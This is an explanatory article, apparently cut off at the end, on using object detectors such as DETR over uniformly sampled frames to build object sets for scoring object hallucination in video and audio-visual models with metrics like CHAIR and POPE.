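# Using object detectors to build ground-truth object sets for hallucination evaluation of video and audio-visual models

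## Why video benchmarks need a list of visible objects

Object hallucination is an error in which a model's output states or confirms that an object is present in an image or video when it is not. Researchers first measured it in image captioning and now also look for it in audio-visual models, language models that take a video's frames and soundtrack as input. Counting these errors requires a record of what each clip shows, but most video and audio datasets label only a few of the visible objects. One remedy is to run an object detector on some of the frames and add the objects it finds to the record. An object detector is a model that returns boxes, class names and confidence scores for the objects in an image.

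A dataset might contain a ten-second clip of a dog barking in a kitchen, labeled only "dog barking". If a model's description of the clip mentions a refrigerator, there may well be one behind the dog, or the model may have added it because kitchens usually have them. The label fits both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from it whether the model hallucinated.

Many video datasets label little of what a clip shows. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2020) collected about 200,000 ten-second YouTube clips for *VGGSound*, a sound-recognition dataset, and gave each clip exactly one of 309 labels, such as "dog barking". An evaluator who has only these labels lacks an *object set*, the list of object classes that count as visible in a clip when someone scores a model's answers. A refrigerator that is visible in a clip but missing from the dataset's labels or captions is an *unlabelled object*.

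### Scoring captions with CHAIR

An evaluator can let a model write freely and check the objects it mentions, or ask it about one object at a time. The usual metric for free text is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They built it on COCO, an image dataset with 80 annotated object classes.

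Their procedure splits each caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps the words to COCO classes through a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a unit, so that the phrase does not add a dog. Words for anything outside the 80 classes drop out of the count. A class that the caption mentions and the object set lacks counts as hallucinated. Two rates follow, one per object and one per caption:

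CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose a model captions two clips labelled "dog barking", the kitchen clip and one of a woman playing with her dog in a park.

| Caption | Classes mentioned | Classes really visible | Hallucinated, given the visible classes | Hallucinated, given only the label "dog" |
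|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog barks beside a refrigerator, with a bowl and a cup on the floor. | dog, refrigerator, bowl, cup | dog, refrigerator, bowl, chair | cup | refrigerator, bowl, cup |
| A woman throws a frisbee to a dog. | person, frisbee, dog | person, frisbee, dog | none | person, frisbee |

The captions contain seven object mentions. With a complete object set, one of them is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/7, or 14%, and CHAIRs is 1/2, or 50%. If the evaluator uses the dataset's label as the object set, five mentions count as wrong, and CHAIRi rises to 71% and CHAIRs to 100% for the same captions. The caption's failure to mention the chair in the kitchen affects neither rate, because CHAIR does not penalise omissions.

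CHAIR's second weakness is that its scores depend on the wording of the prompt, even when the object set stays the same. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the same models with two prompts, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". With the second prompt, CHAIRi for LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. Its average caption also grew from 64 words to 91, and longer captions have more room for mistakes. Changing the prompt also reversed the order of some models.

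### Asking yes/no questions with POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. The evaluator asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and accepts only yes or no, so caption length no longer affects the result and most of the word matching is unnecessary. The standard version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the object set (correct answer "Yes") and three about objects outside it (correct answer "No").

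The even split is meant to expose models that agree with everything. In the 2023 tests, MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" almost every time and was 50% accurate, the same as a coin toss. Yet its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is POPE's main metric, was about 67%. Readers of POPE results therefore need the share of "Yes" answers as well as the F1 score.

How hard the "No" questions are depends on how the evaluator picks the absent objects:

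- Random: any classes outside the object set. For the kitchen this might be a surfboard.
- Popular: the classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset and outside this image's object set, such as a person.
- Adversarial: the classes that most often appear together with the listed objects, but are not themselves on the list. If the set contains a refrigerator, an oven is a likely choice.

InstructBLIP, the best model Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the random setting, 81.4% in the popular setting and 74.4% in the adversarial setting. This fits their other finding that models tend to hallucinate objects that are common in the training data or usually appear alongside something that is in the picture.

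CHAIR and POPE are still in regular use. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports scores for both on 500 COCO images, and *HaloProbe* (2026) applies CHAIR to captions from newer models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists CC-Eval among their successors. CC-Eval uses GPT-4 instead of the synonym list to identify the objects in each caption, but it still compares them with human annotations of the image.

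### Unlisted means absent

CHAIR and POPE both assume that any object missing from the object set is also missing from the picture. This assumption determines which mentions count as errors in CHAIR and which questions have "No" as their right answer in POPE. When it fails, a model loses points for correctly reporting an object that the set omits. For example, if a video shows a dog and a refrigerator but the object set contains only "dog", the answer to "Is there a refrigerator in the video?" is recorded as "No", and a model that notices the refrigerator and answers "Yes" is marked wrong. Adversarial questions are the most exposed to this problem because they concern classes that are likely to be in the scene.

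For COCO images, it is roughly reasonable to assume that a class with no label is absent, because eight workers checked each image. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, had each worker go through the classes in groups. A worker first decided whether the image contained any animals, for example, and if it did, dragged an icon for "dog" or "cat" onto the animal. A class went forward if any of the eight workers marked it, and later stages removed false alarms. If each worker has an even chance of spotting a class, all eight miss it with a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Lin and colleagues estimated from how recall grew with more workers that eight of them found over 99% of the classes present.

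This holds only for COCO's 80 classes. Lin and colleagues planned 91 classes but left 11 out of the 2014 release, including window, door, mirror and plate. COCO's labels therefore don't show whether an image contains a window, so CHAIR ignores the word.

COCO's labelling is also incomplete within its 80 classes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate COCO's 5,000 validation images and ended up with 40% more objects (51,487 against 36,781). In a separate expert review of 600 images, the original annotations lacked 13.1% of the visible objects. These figures overstate the problem for CHAIR and POPE because they count individual objects, mostly small, half hidden or in a crowd, while an object set only lists classes. If annotators labelled five chairs and overlooked a sixth, the set is still right. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and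 Hein (2025) checked POPE's own questions, which is a more direct test, and found the object visible in 1.7% of those with the answer "No".

Even on COCO, one source of labels was not enough. Rohrbach and colleagues merged the object annotations with the classes mentioned in each image's human-written reference captions. Annotators did not mark coffee tables or side tables under COCO's "dining table" class, while people writing captions call all of them "table". Captions, however, often leave out objects that are plainly in the scene. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the measured hallucination rates went up, and they judged the higher rates to be wrong.

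### Why the assumption is weak for video

Few video datasets have been checked for every object class the way COCO was, partly because the work takes so long. Finding which classes appeared in COCO's 328,000 images took about 20,000 hours, or some 3.7 minutes per image. At that pace, ten frames from each of the 15,446 clips in VGGSound's test set would take around 9,400 hours. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames share most of their objects, but few groups have time for even a fraction of that work. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *MESH*, a hallucination benchmark built on television clips, that existing object annotations for video are sparser than those for images.

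Objects in a video also come and go, so a label that is correct for one frame may be wrong for the next, and the object set for a whole clip has to include whatever appears in any part of it. VGGSound selected its clips by running image classifiers over each downloaded video, taking the frames that scored highest for the wanted class, and cutting five seconds on either side. The visual evidence for a label is therefore strongest in the middle of the clip, and an object that appears only at second eight did not affect the selection. *VGGSounder* (Zverev, Wiedemer et al., 2025) describes a clip that begins with a man speaking and then cuts to a cannon firing, where a single label can cover at most one of the two.

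Another problem is that sound datasets label what is heard rather than what is seen. For AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second clips, Google had annotators verify the presence of sounds, so a silent refrigerator in the background would not be labeled. The labels are incomplete even for sounds. *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification* (2021) reports that AudioSet's annotators judged between 2 and 15 labels per clip. They were not asked about the other classes, so a missing label often means only that nobody checked for that sound.

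Sound labels can also lead evaluators to include objects that are not visible. Chen and colleagues filtered VGGSound to try to ensure that every clip showed the source of its sound. But when Zverev and colleagues had people re-annotate the test set, they found that sound and picture did not match in 48.43% of the clips. The mismatches included birdsong without a visible bird, voice-overs, and music over a still image. More than a quarter of the labels in the new version describe things that are audible but not visible. The dog in a clip labelled "dog barking" may therefore be off screen. If an evaluator adds "dog" to the object set from the label alone, a model's output that wrongly includes a visible dog will be marked as correct.

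The new annotations solve part of the problem, since most clips now have several labels, each with a note on whether it is visible or audible. But the labels still come only from VGGSound's sound classes. Chairs don't make enough noise to have a class, so annotators can't list them even when they are in view.

*Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning* (Ullah and Mohanta, 2022) introduced the first hallucination metric for video captions, COAHA (caption object and action hallucination assessment). Ullah and Mohanta wanted a metric like CHAIR, but video captioning datasets had no object annotations, so COAHA takes its object set from the reference captions instead. The two datasets they used have many reference captions per video, with about 40 in MSVD (1,970 videos) and 20 in MSR-VTT (10,000 videos).

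COAHA adds an object score to an action score. The object score is

OH = (d₁ + d₂ + … ) ÷ T

where each d belongs to one hallucinated object and is its average distance in meaning from all the objects in the reference captions, and T is the average length of those captions. (The paper's formula has cosine similarity in the place of distance, but its explanation and its examples only make sense with a distance.) For a video of a man riding a motorcycle, a caption with a horse in place of the motorcycle scores 8.12, and one with a car scores 5.10. The grading by meaning is meant to go easy on synonyms. It does so only in part, because "motorbike" is close to "motorcycle" but still far from "man", and the average takes in both.

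Grading does not help with unlabelled objects. If none of the 20 or 40 people who described the kitchen clip mentioned the refrigerator, COAHA counts a model's mention of it as a hallucination, with a larger penalty the less related refrigerators are to dogs. Rohrbach and colleagues had tried the same caption-only object set on COCO and rejected it. Twenty captions surely cover more objects than COCO's five, but people who describe the same short video tend to mention the same few things.

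### Human-checked and machine-made lists

Evaluators can identify hallucinations without an object set. For *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025), people compared 4,000 machine-written captions with the videos and marked the hallucinated passages directly. Those labels only cover those captions, so the next model's captions would need another round of reading. An object set takes effort to build once but can then be used to evaluate any number of models, so evaluators keep trying to build one and use machines to help.

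Evaluators can have people check a software-generated object list against the clip or use the list unchecked, and they often call either result "ground truth". Zverev and colleagues had software propose about 30 labels per clip, with settings that recovered 93% of the labels in a small expert-made reference set. People then marked each proposed label as audible, visible, both or neither, and could add classes that the software had missed. For *AVHBench*, a hallucination benchmark for audio-visual models, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) also had annotators correct information that began as machine-generated tags. Li and colleagues write that POPE takes its "ground-truth objects" from human annotations or from an automatic segmentation tool such as SEEM, a model that outlines and names the objects in an image.

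Li and colleagues tried both human labels and SEEM's labels on COCO. On adversarial questions, MiniGPT-4's F1 score was 71.37 with the human labels and 62.70 with SEEM's. They attribute the gap to SEEM's finer labels, which make the questions harder. That may be right, but they don't report having people check SEEM's labels, so we can't tell whether the gap comes from finer labels or wrong ones. They also find it reassuring that the three models they compared mostly kept their order. Ranked by accuracy, the models kept their order in all three settings (random, popular and adversarial). Ranked by F1, they kept it on random and popular questions, but on adversarial ones LLaVA, which answered "Yes" over 99% of the time, moved ahead of MiniGPT-4.

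DETR (Detection Transformer) is a widely used detector whose standard versions learn COCO's 80 classes. An object set it produces is unverified machine output until someone checks it against the clips. If "refrigerator" is missing from the set, we know only that DETR did not report one in the frames it received. A hallucination rate based on such a list partly measures how often the detector and the model being tested disagree, and some of those disagreements will be the detector's mistakes.

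## Running DETR over sampled frames, step by step

To build an object set with DETR, an evaluator runs it on frames taken at equal intervals across the clip (uniform sampling). For a clip of T seconds, the steps are:

1. Choose N frame times. One common rule takes the centre of each of N equal segments: tᵢ = (i − 0.5) × T ÷ N, for i = 1 to N.
2. Run DETR on each frame. It returns 100 outputs per frame, each with a box and a probability for every class and for "no object".
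3. Drop the outputs whose most probable class is "no object", and those that score below the confidence threshold.
4. Translate the remaining class names into the benchmark's vocabulary.
5. Take the union over frames, so that a class found in any one frame counts as found in the clip.
6. Merge the result with the existing labels, except those that only describe a sound.
7. Mark as unlabelled objects the detected classes that appear nowhere in the dataset's labels or captions.

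In pseudocode:

```
detections = []
for i in 1..N:
    frame = clip at time (i - 0.5) * T / N
    for output in DETR(frame):                  # 100 outputs
        class, score = most probable class, its probability
        if class == "no object" or score < threshold: skip
        if class not in name_map: skip
        add (name_map[class], i, score) to detections

found      = names detected in at least k frames   # k = 1 is the union
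object_set = found ∪ visible_labels
unlabelled = found − all_labels
```

Here `all_labels` holds everything the dataset's labels and captions mention, and `visible_labels` holds only the part that describes the picture. If a clip in a sound dataset is labeled "dog barking", "dog" belongs in `all_labels` but not in `visible_labels`, because the dog may be off screen.

### How DETR works

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR to simplify object detection. Most detectors of the time scored a large set of candidate boxes or positions, then used hand-written rules to remove near-duplicates. DETR produces its final list of objects in a single pass.

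A convolutional network (ResNet-50 in the standard version) first turns the frame into a grid of image features that is 32 times smaller than the frame in each direction. A frame of 1,056 × 800 pixels becomes 33 × 25 cells, each with 2,048 numbers that describe that part of the picture. DETR reduces the 2,048 numbers to 256 per cell, adds a code for the cell's position, and passes all 825 cells to a transformer encoder.

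Each of the encoder's six layers lets every cell use information from all the others, which helps the model group parts of the picture that belong together. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points and accuracy on large objects by 6.0.

A decoder, also with six layers, then turns the grid into detections. It starts from 100 learned vectors called object queries, which work as slots for possible objects. The decoder processes all the slots in parallel, and each slot uses information from the others and from the encoded grid. A small network converts each slot into a box and a set of class probabilities. The slots specialise in regions of the picture and box sizes, but apparently not in classes. DETR found all 24 giraffes in a test image made by Carion and colleagues, although no COCO training image has more than 13.

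COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most of the 100 slots have nothing to report and need a way to say so. That is the purpose of the "no object" class. During training, DETR pairs each annotated object with exactly one slot. For every possible pair it computes

cost = box error − probability the slot gives to the object's class

and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. Training then pushes each paired slot towards the class and box of its object, and every unpaired slot towards "no object".

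Suppose a training image shows one dog, and two slots both put a box around it. DETR matches the dog to only the better prediction and penalizes the other slot for predicting anything except "no object". Over many images, the slots learn not to duplicate each other's detections.

This is why DETR does not need non-maximum suppression, the usual step that deletes a box if it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. Carion and colleagues tested this by applying the step after each decoder layer. It improved accuracy after the first layer, where the slots have not yet been able to coordinate, but slightly lowered it after the last layers by deleting correct detections.

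Duplicate detections hardly matter for an object set, because two boxes around the same dog still add only "dog" to the list. An evaluator who prefers a different detector can therefore leave its duplicate removal at the default setting with little harm. Duplicates would matter for a benchmark that asks how many dogs there are.

### What the score means

DETR's score for a slot is the probability of the slot's most likely object class. The probabilities for all classes and "no object" add up to 1, so a slot might have 0.74 for dog, 0.15 for cat, 0.08 for "no object" and 0.03 for everything else. The score of 0.74 applies only to that slot in that frame and is not the probability that the clip contains a dog.

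Nor does it mean that 74% of such detections are right. There is a reason to expect DETR's scores to run high: because so many slots are empty, Carion and colleagues gave "no object" only a tenth of the normal weight in the class part of the training loss. Suppose outputs of a certain kind match a real object in a share q of cases. If p is the score, the average loss is

−q log p − 0.1 (1 − q) log(1 − p)

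which is lowest at

p = q ÷ (q + 0.1 (1 − q))

With q = 0.5, p is 0.91, so a model that had learned this loss perfectly would give a score of 0.91 to detections that match an object only half the time. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a match rate of 9%, and one of 0.85 to 36%.

Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, because it considers only one class against "no object" and assumes an ideally trained network. Some "unmatched" outputs are also second boxes on real objects, which do no harm to an object set. But the calculation is a good reason not to treat 0.5 as "more likely than not", and not to copy a threshold from one detector to another.

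If the threshold is below 0.5, the way the code handles "no object" can change which objects are kept. For example, a slot might have a probability of 0.55 for "no object" and 0.40 for chair. The procedure above discards this slot, but some code ignores the "no object" probability and takes the most probable real class, so it would keep the chair at a threshold of 0.35. Above 0.5, both methods give the same result because any class that passes the threshold must be the most probable one.

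Carion and colleagues did something similar for their published accuracy figures. Whenever a slot predicted "no object", they used its second most probable class instead, with that class's score. This raised accuracy by 2 points compared with dropping the empty slots, because extra correct detections raise their metric even at low scores. An object set doesn't rank classes by score, so a class included at 0.05 counts as much as one at 0.99. Evaluators should therefore drop the empty slots, which makes their setup slightly different from the one behind the published figures.

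### Accuracy on COCO

Those figures are average precision (AP) scores, which run from 0 to 100. For each class, AP summarises the share of detections that are correct as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more of the objects. The score is then averaged over the classes and over several minimum overlaps between the predicted and annotated boxes. AP50 uses only the loosest minimum, 50%. COCO counts objects under 32 × 32 pixels as small and those over 96 × 96 as large.

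These are the 2020 results of Carion and colleagues on COCO's validation images, next to Faster R-CNN, an established detector that they retrained for longer than usual. Its training still ran for only 109 epochs (passes over the training images), against 500 for DETR:

| Model | AP | AP50 | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50, FPN) | 42.0 | 62.1 | 26.6 | 45.4 | 53.4 |
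| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 61.1 |
| DETR (ResNet-50, finer grid) | 43.3 | 63.1 | 22.5 | 47.3 | 61.1 |
| DETR (ResNet-101, finer grid) | 44.9 | 64.7 | 23.7 | 49.5 | 62.3 |

The standard DETR matches Faster R-CNN overall but does much better on large objects and worse on small ones. An object set built with it is therefore fairly reliable for refrigerators and sofas, but not for cups, phones and remote controls. This is partly because the grid is coarse, so a small object covers about one cell. Doubling the grid's resolution raised small-object AP by only 2 points and cut the speed from 28 images per second to 12.

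AP penalises badly placed boxes as well as missed objects, so it doesn't measure the share of objects that DETR finds. An object set uses only the class names, and a loose box around a chair still puts "chair" on the list. AP50 is therefore the more relevant column, because it accepts looser boxes. However, the test images are COCO photographs, which resemble the training images more than a blurred frame from a YouTube clip does, so both scores may overstate how well DETR works on video.

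DETR is also no longer the best detector in its family. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) limited each query's attention to a few points in the image. The resulting model was more accurate, especially on small objects, and needed a tenth of the training epochs. There is now little reason to choose the original DETR except to match earlier results, and the rest of the procedure works the same way with a newer detector.

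The main advantage of any of these models is speed. Ten frames from each clip in VGGSound's test set make 154,460 images. At 28 images per second, DETR would process them in about an hour and a half, plus the time to decode the video. COCO's manual procedure would take 9,400 hours.

### Choosing the frames

The number of frames to sample depends on the shortest appearance that should count. When frames are taken at segment centres, an object that stays in view for at least T/N seconds will appear in at least one of them. For 8 frames from a ten-second clip, this is 1.25 seconds. Covering every object visible for at least half a second in the same clip takes 20 frames. DETR may still miss an object that appears in a sampled frame.

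The detector should also sample frames at least as densely as any model in the comparison. In *VidHalluc* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations about events in videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B takes 32 frames per video, or one every 0.31 seconds in a ten-second clip. If the detector runs on only 8 frames, the model can correctly report an object that appeared only between two of them, and the evaluator will record a hallucination. Ideally, the detector should also run on the exact frames that each model received.

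Sampling more frames takes more computing time. It also lets false detections accumulate along with real objects, because under the union rule each extra frame can add classes but never remove one. Neighbouring frames also look much alike, so an object that is too small for DETR to detect in one frame will probably be too small in the next.

To see whether N is large enough, an evaluator can triple it on a subset of clips and count the new classes DETR detects. Tripling keeps all the original frames because the centre of each old segment is also the centre of a new one. Doubling would replace every frame, so the evaluator could not tell whether a change came from having more frames or different ones.

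The main alternative to segment centres is to spread the frames from the first to the last:

tᵢ = (i − 1) × T ÷ (N − 1)

This catches objects that are in view only at the very start or end. But it leaves wider gaps between frames, 1.43 seconds instead of 1.25 for 8 frames in ten seconds. The formula also places a frame at exactly T seconds, when the clip has already ended. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second, the last frame starts at 9.97 seconds, so the code has to cap the sampling time there or it may return an error or an empty image.

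Whole videos often open and close with a fade or a title card, which wastes the first and last sampled frames, so segment centres are the safer default. This is less of a problem for excerpts from the middle of longer videos, such as those in VGGSound, where the choice is mostly a matter of convention.

Uniform sampling ignores the video's content, so it can land on a blurred frame or skip a short shot. Yang and colleagues list motion blur among the things that make it hard to annotate every object in a single frame, and it makes detection harder too. An evaluator can reduce blur by taking the sharpest of a few frames around each time tᵢ, or cover short shots by adding one frame for every cut. Both are sensible, but they require reporting more settings and sharing more code, while anyone can reproduce uniform sampling from one formula.

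### Setting the threshold and combining frames

A low threshold keeps more real objects but also more false ones. No value is right for every dataset, so it is best to have people label a few clips, try several thresholds on them, and leave those clips out of the final evaluation.

Published thresholds are only a rough guide because they are specific to particular models and tasks. Carion and colleagues dropped detections scoring below 0.85 when they used DETR for a related task, outlining every object and surface in an image. *ReTAC* (2026), a system for answering spatial questions about videos, uses Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects described in text, with default thresholds of 0.35 for boxes and 0.25 for text. Grounding DINO computes its scores differently from DETR, so these lower thresholds aren't necessarily more lenient than DETR's 0.85.

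Storing every detection above a very low score, say 0.1, with its frame number lets the evaluator change the threshold later without rerunning the detector.

The next choice after the threshold is whether to combine frames by union or by some form of voting. The union fits the definition of an object set, which covers anything visible in any part of the clip. *HALLELUAI* (2026), a system that checks AI-generated videos for errors, combines frames the same way. It samples frames uniformly, uses a multimodal language model to decide whether each one contains a new object that should not be there, and flags the video if any frame does.

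With the union, one bad frame is enough to put a false class on the list. Voting requires a detection in at least k frames, which removes one-frame errors but also objects that were only briefly in view. With 8 frames in ten seconds and a two-frame requirement, an object may need to stay in view for up to 2.5 seconds. Voting works better when the frames are close together. A reasonable compromise is to accept a class if it appears in two frames, or in one frame with a very high score.

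Tracking is a more careful form of voting. *MACD* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in video models, runs a detector based on YOLOv11 on each frame and links boxes that overlap and move consistently. It fills short gaps where the detector missed an object and removes unstable tracks. It keeps small and half-hidden objects because models often hallucinate about these. But tracking needs closely spaced frames. A dog can cross the kitchen in 1.25 seconds, so its boxes in two sampled frames may not overlap.

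### Matching names and merging labels

DETR returns COCO's class names, such as "couch" and "tv", where a benchmark may use "sofa" and "television". Without a mapping between these names, a model that mentions a sofa loses a point even though DETR found the couch. The same mapping has to apply to the detector's classes, the dataset's labels and the words in the model's captions.

Synonyms are easy to match, but many pairs of names overlap only partly. A detection can support a more general word but not a more specific one. For example, a detected "dog" supports "animal", but a detected "person" does not support "woman". COCO's "mouse" is the computer accessory, so it should not match a squeaking mouse in a dataset of animal sounds.

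Matching single words also fails when a word has two uses. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which scores captions with CHAIR, reports that the metric often treated "orange" as the fruit when the caption meant the colour. The study removed such words from its main results. With a detector-built set, "an orange shirt" counts as a hallucination if the set doesn't contain the fruit, and as a correct mention if DETR detected one.

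Some of the benchmark's classes will have no counterpart in COCO. The evaluator should record these as "not checked" instead of "absent" and score them only if another source covers them. A detector with more classes leaves fewer gaps. *DETECLAP* (2024), for instance, uses the 600 Open Images classes for its object lists on VGGSound and AudioSet, although it uses the lists to train a model rather than evaluate one.

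The mapping has to come before the merge. Otherwise, if a caption mentions a sofa and DETR finds a couch, the evaluator will count the couch as an unlabelled object.

Merging takes the union of the detected classes and the existing visual labels. Rohrbach and colleagues combined object annotations with captions in CHAIR for the same reason, since each source alone missed too much. If the existing labels are captions, the evaluator first has to extract the objects from them, as Ullah and Mohanta did for COAHA with spaCy, a language-processing library that can pick out nouns and names. But not every noun in a caption refers to something visible in the video. For example, "A man talks about his dog" should add a man to the object set but not a dog.

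Kim and colleagues used a language model for this step in AVHBench. They filled gaps in the captions with the output of an image tagger, a model that names what is in a picture without drawing boxes. GPT-4 then used the tags and captions to sort the objects into those that are seen and heard, seen but silent, or heard but out of view. This handles the barking dog more flexibly than a fixed rule, but GPT-4 had only text to work from at this step, so it could repeat the tagger's mistakes, which the annotators then had to catch.

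Each entry in the merged set should include its source. If DETR is later found to confuse two classes often, the evaluator can remove its detections of those classes without changing the human labels.

### A worked example

This example uses the ten-second kitchen clip from earlier, which is labelled "dog barking" and shows a dog, a refrigerator, a bowl and a chair. The benchmark uses COCO's names, except that it uses "fridge" instead of "refrigerator". The evaluator takes 8 frames at segment centres and sets the threshold at 0.70. All scores below are invented, and the table leaves out the hundreds of outputs that were "no object" or scored under 0.50.

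| Frame | Time (s) | DETR's detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | refrigerator 0.97, dog 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.875 | refrigerator 0.98, dog 0.96 |
| 3 | 3.125 | refrigerator 0.96, dog 0.99, bowl 0.64 |
| 4 | 4.375 | refrigerator 0.91, dog 0.99, bowl 0.83 |
| 5 | 5.625 | dog 0.98, chair 0.58 |
| 6 | 6.875 | dog 0.97, chair 0.88 |
| 7 | 8.125 | dog 0.74, chair 0.93, suitcase 0.76 |
| 8 | 9.375 | chair 0.95, cat 0.55 |

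The camera follows the dog from the refrigerator to the chair. In the last frame only the dog's tail is still in view, and DETR takes it for a cat. The "suitcase" is a black rubbish bin. After the threshold, the mapping and the union, five classes remain:

| Class | Frames at 0.70 or above | Highest score | In the dataset's labels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 0.99 | yes, as a sound | visible, already labelled |
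| fridge | 4 | 0.98 | no | unlabelled object |
| chair | 3 | 0.95 | no | unlabelled object |
| bowl | 1 | 0.83 | no | unlabelled object |
| suitcase | 1 | 0.76 | no | marked as unlabelled, but false |

The final object set is {dog, fridge, chair, bowl, suitcase}. The model's caption was "A dog barks beside a refrigerator, with a bowl and a cup on the floor." With only the dataset's label, three of the caption's four objects counted as hallucinated. With the new set, only the cup does, which is correct. The false suitcase detection doesn't affect this caption's score, but if a model did mention a suitcase, the hallucination would not be counted.

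Other settings would have given different object sets. A threshold of 0.50 adds the cat. Requiring an object to be detected in at least two frames removes the suitcase but also the bowl, as does taking the union over frames with a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.80 would happen to give the correct set, but the evaluator can only know this because someone has watched the clip. On another clip, a false detection may well score higher than a real one.

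### Settings to report

Since small changes have such effects, "we ran DETR on the frames" is not enough for anyone to rebuild the object set. A paper should give at least the following, here filled in for the kitchen clip:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Frames | 8 per clip, at segment centres; if no frame starts at that exact time, the one before it |
| Detector | DETR with ResNet-50, trained on COCO 2017, with the name and version of the downloaded weights |
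| Image size | shorter side scaled to 800 pixels, longer side at most 1,333 |
| Filtering | drop outputs whose top class is "no object", then all scores under 0.70 |
| Combination | union (one frame is enough) |
| Vocabulary | the full mapping table, including classes without a match |
| Existing labels | sound labels, used only to decide which detections are new |
| Human checks | none |

The image size is easy to forget, but it affects how many cells a small object covers. It also helps to publish the raw detections with their scores and frame times. Others can then test different thresholds without the original videos, which matters for datasets built on YouTube because clips disappear from the site.

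### Detectors on video frames in published work

It is unclear whether any published hallucination benchmark for video or audio-visual models builds its object set by running DETR over uniformly sampled frames. Work on scoring still-image captions provides a precedent, and several video papers use parts of the procedure for other purposes.

Ullah and Mohanta sampled 28 frames uniformly from each video, which is one every 0.7 seconds for MSR-VTT's clips of about 20 seconds, and ran a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO on each frame. They kept the most prominent objects in each frame, averaged their features, and used these only as input to their captioning model. Their hallucination metric, COAHA, takes its object list only from the reference captions, although the detector they were already running could have supplied a second list.

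*MACD* and *ReTAC* also run detectors on video frames, but not to score hallucinations. *MACD* uses its tracks to make altered versions of a video, which help the model rely more on the visual input. *ReTAC* uses detection as one of several tools for answering a question. The system picks the frames and up to eight objects to look for, so it never produces a general list of what the clip shows. According to its documentation, a missed detection does not establish that an object is absent, yet CHAIR and POPE treat an object as absent when it is missing from the ground-truth list.

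Recent audio-visual evaluations have mostly used language models for the comparison instead of object sets. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for judging image captions do not transfer to video, where things move, change and make sounds. They had a language model compare each caption with reference captions and score it from 0 to 1. For the visual part, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human judgements. An object set can't show whether a caption puts events in the right order. It answers the narrower question of whether an object, such as a refrigerator, was present. Reference captions can leave such objects out, and the detector is meant to fill that gap.

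Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, tested whether models report sounds that are missing from first-person videos. Their 1,000 questions are based on human descriptions of what the camera wearer does and on audio captions written by Qwen2.5-Omni. People reviewed the questions to remove repetitive or badly worded ones. Qwen2.5-Omni also scored highest of the four models tested. It may be the best of the four, or its score may be inflated, because a model that makes the same mistake in its caption and its answer would be marked correct.

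If a video model uses an object detector to avoid hallucinations, as *MACD* does, the evaluator should build the object set with a different detector, preferably one trained on different data. If both use the same detector and it mistakes a bin for a suitcase, "suitcase" may appear in both the model's answer and the object set, and the evaluation would miss the hallucination.

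## Other ways to find the objects

DETR can report only the 80 classes it learned from COCO, which leave out many things people film, such as trees, doors, drums, guitars and microphones. COCO's "keyboard" class covers computer keyboards, not musical ones. For a clip of a band playing in a garden, DETR might return only "person", "chair" and "bottle", even if it made no errors. The gap is especially a problem for evaluating audio-visual models, because sound datasets such as VGGSound contain many instruments, tools and machines.

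Using more frames or a lower threshold won't help a detector recognize classes it wasn't trained on. It may add errors, since a detector can assign an object outside its classes to the most similar class it has. COCO has no class for rubbish bins, so a detector trained on it could label the bin in the kitchen clip a suitcase. An evaluator has to limit the test to COCO's 80 classes or find other objects by another method.

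### Detectors that search for named objects

An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text, so an evaluator can use it to detect guitars without training it on a "guitar" class. It scores each candidate box by how well the box's contents match each name, and returns boxes and scores, as DETR does.

OWLv2 encodes the object names and the image separately and then compares them, while Grounding DINO, GLIP and OmDet-Turbo mix the names into the image features before scoring any boxes. In those three detectors, the result for one name can therefore depend on the others in the query. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on forest photographs. GLIP's AP for people was 48.6 when the query contained only "person" and 58.7 when it also contained "gloves". OWLv2 scored 58.0 both times.

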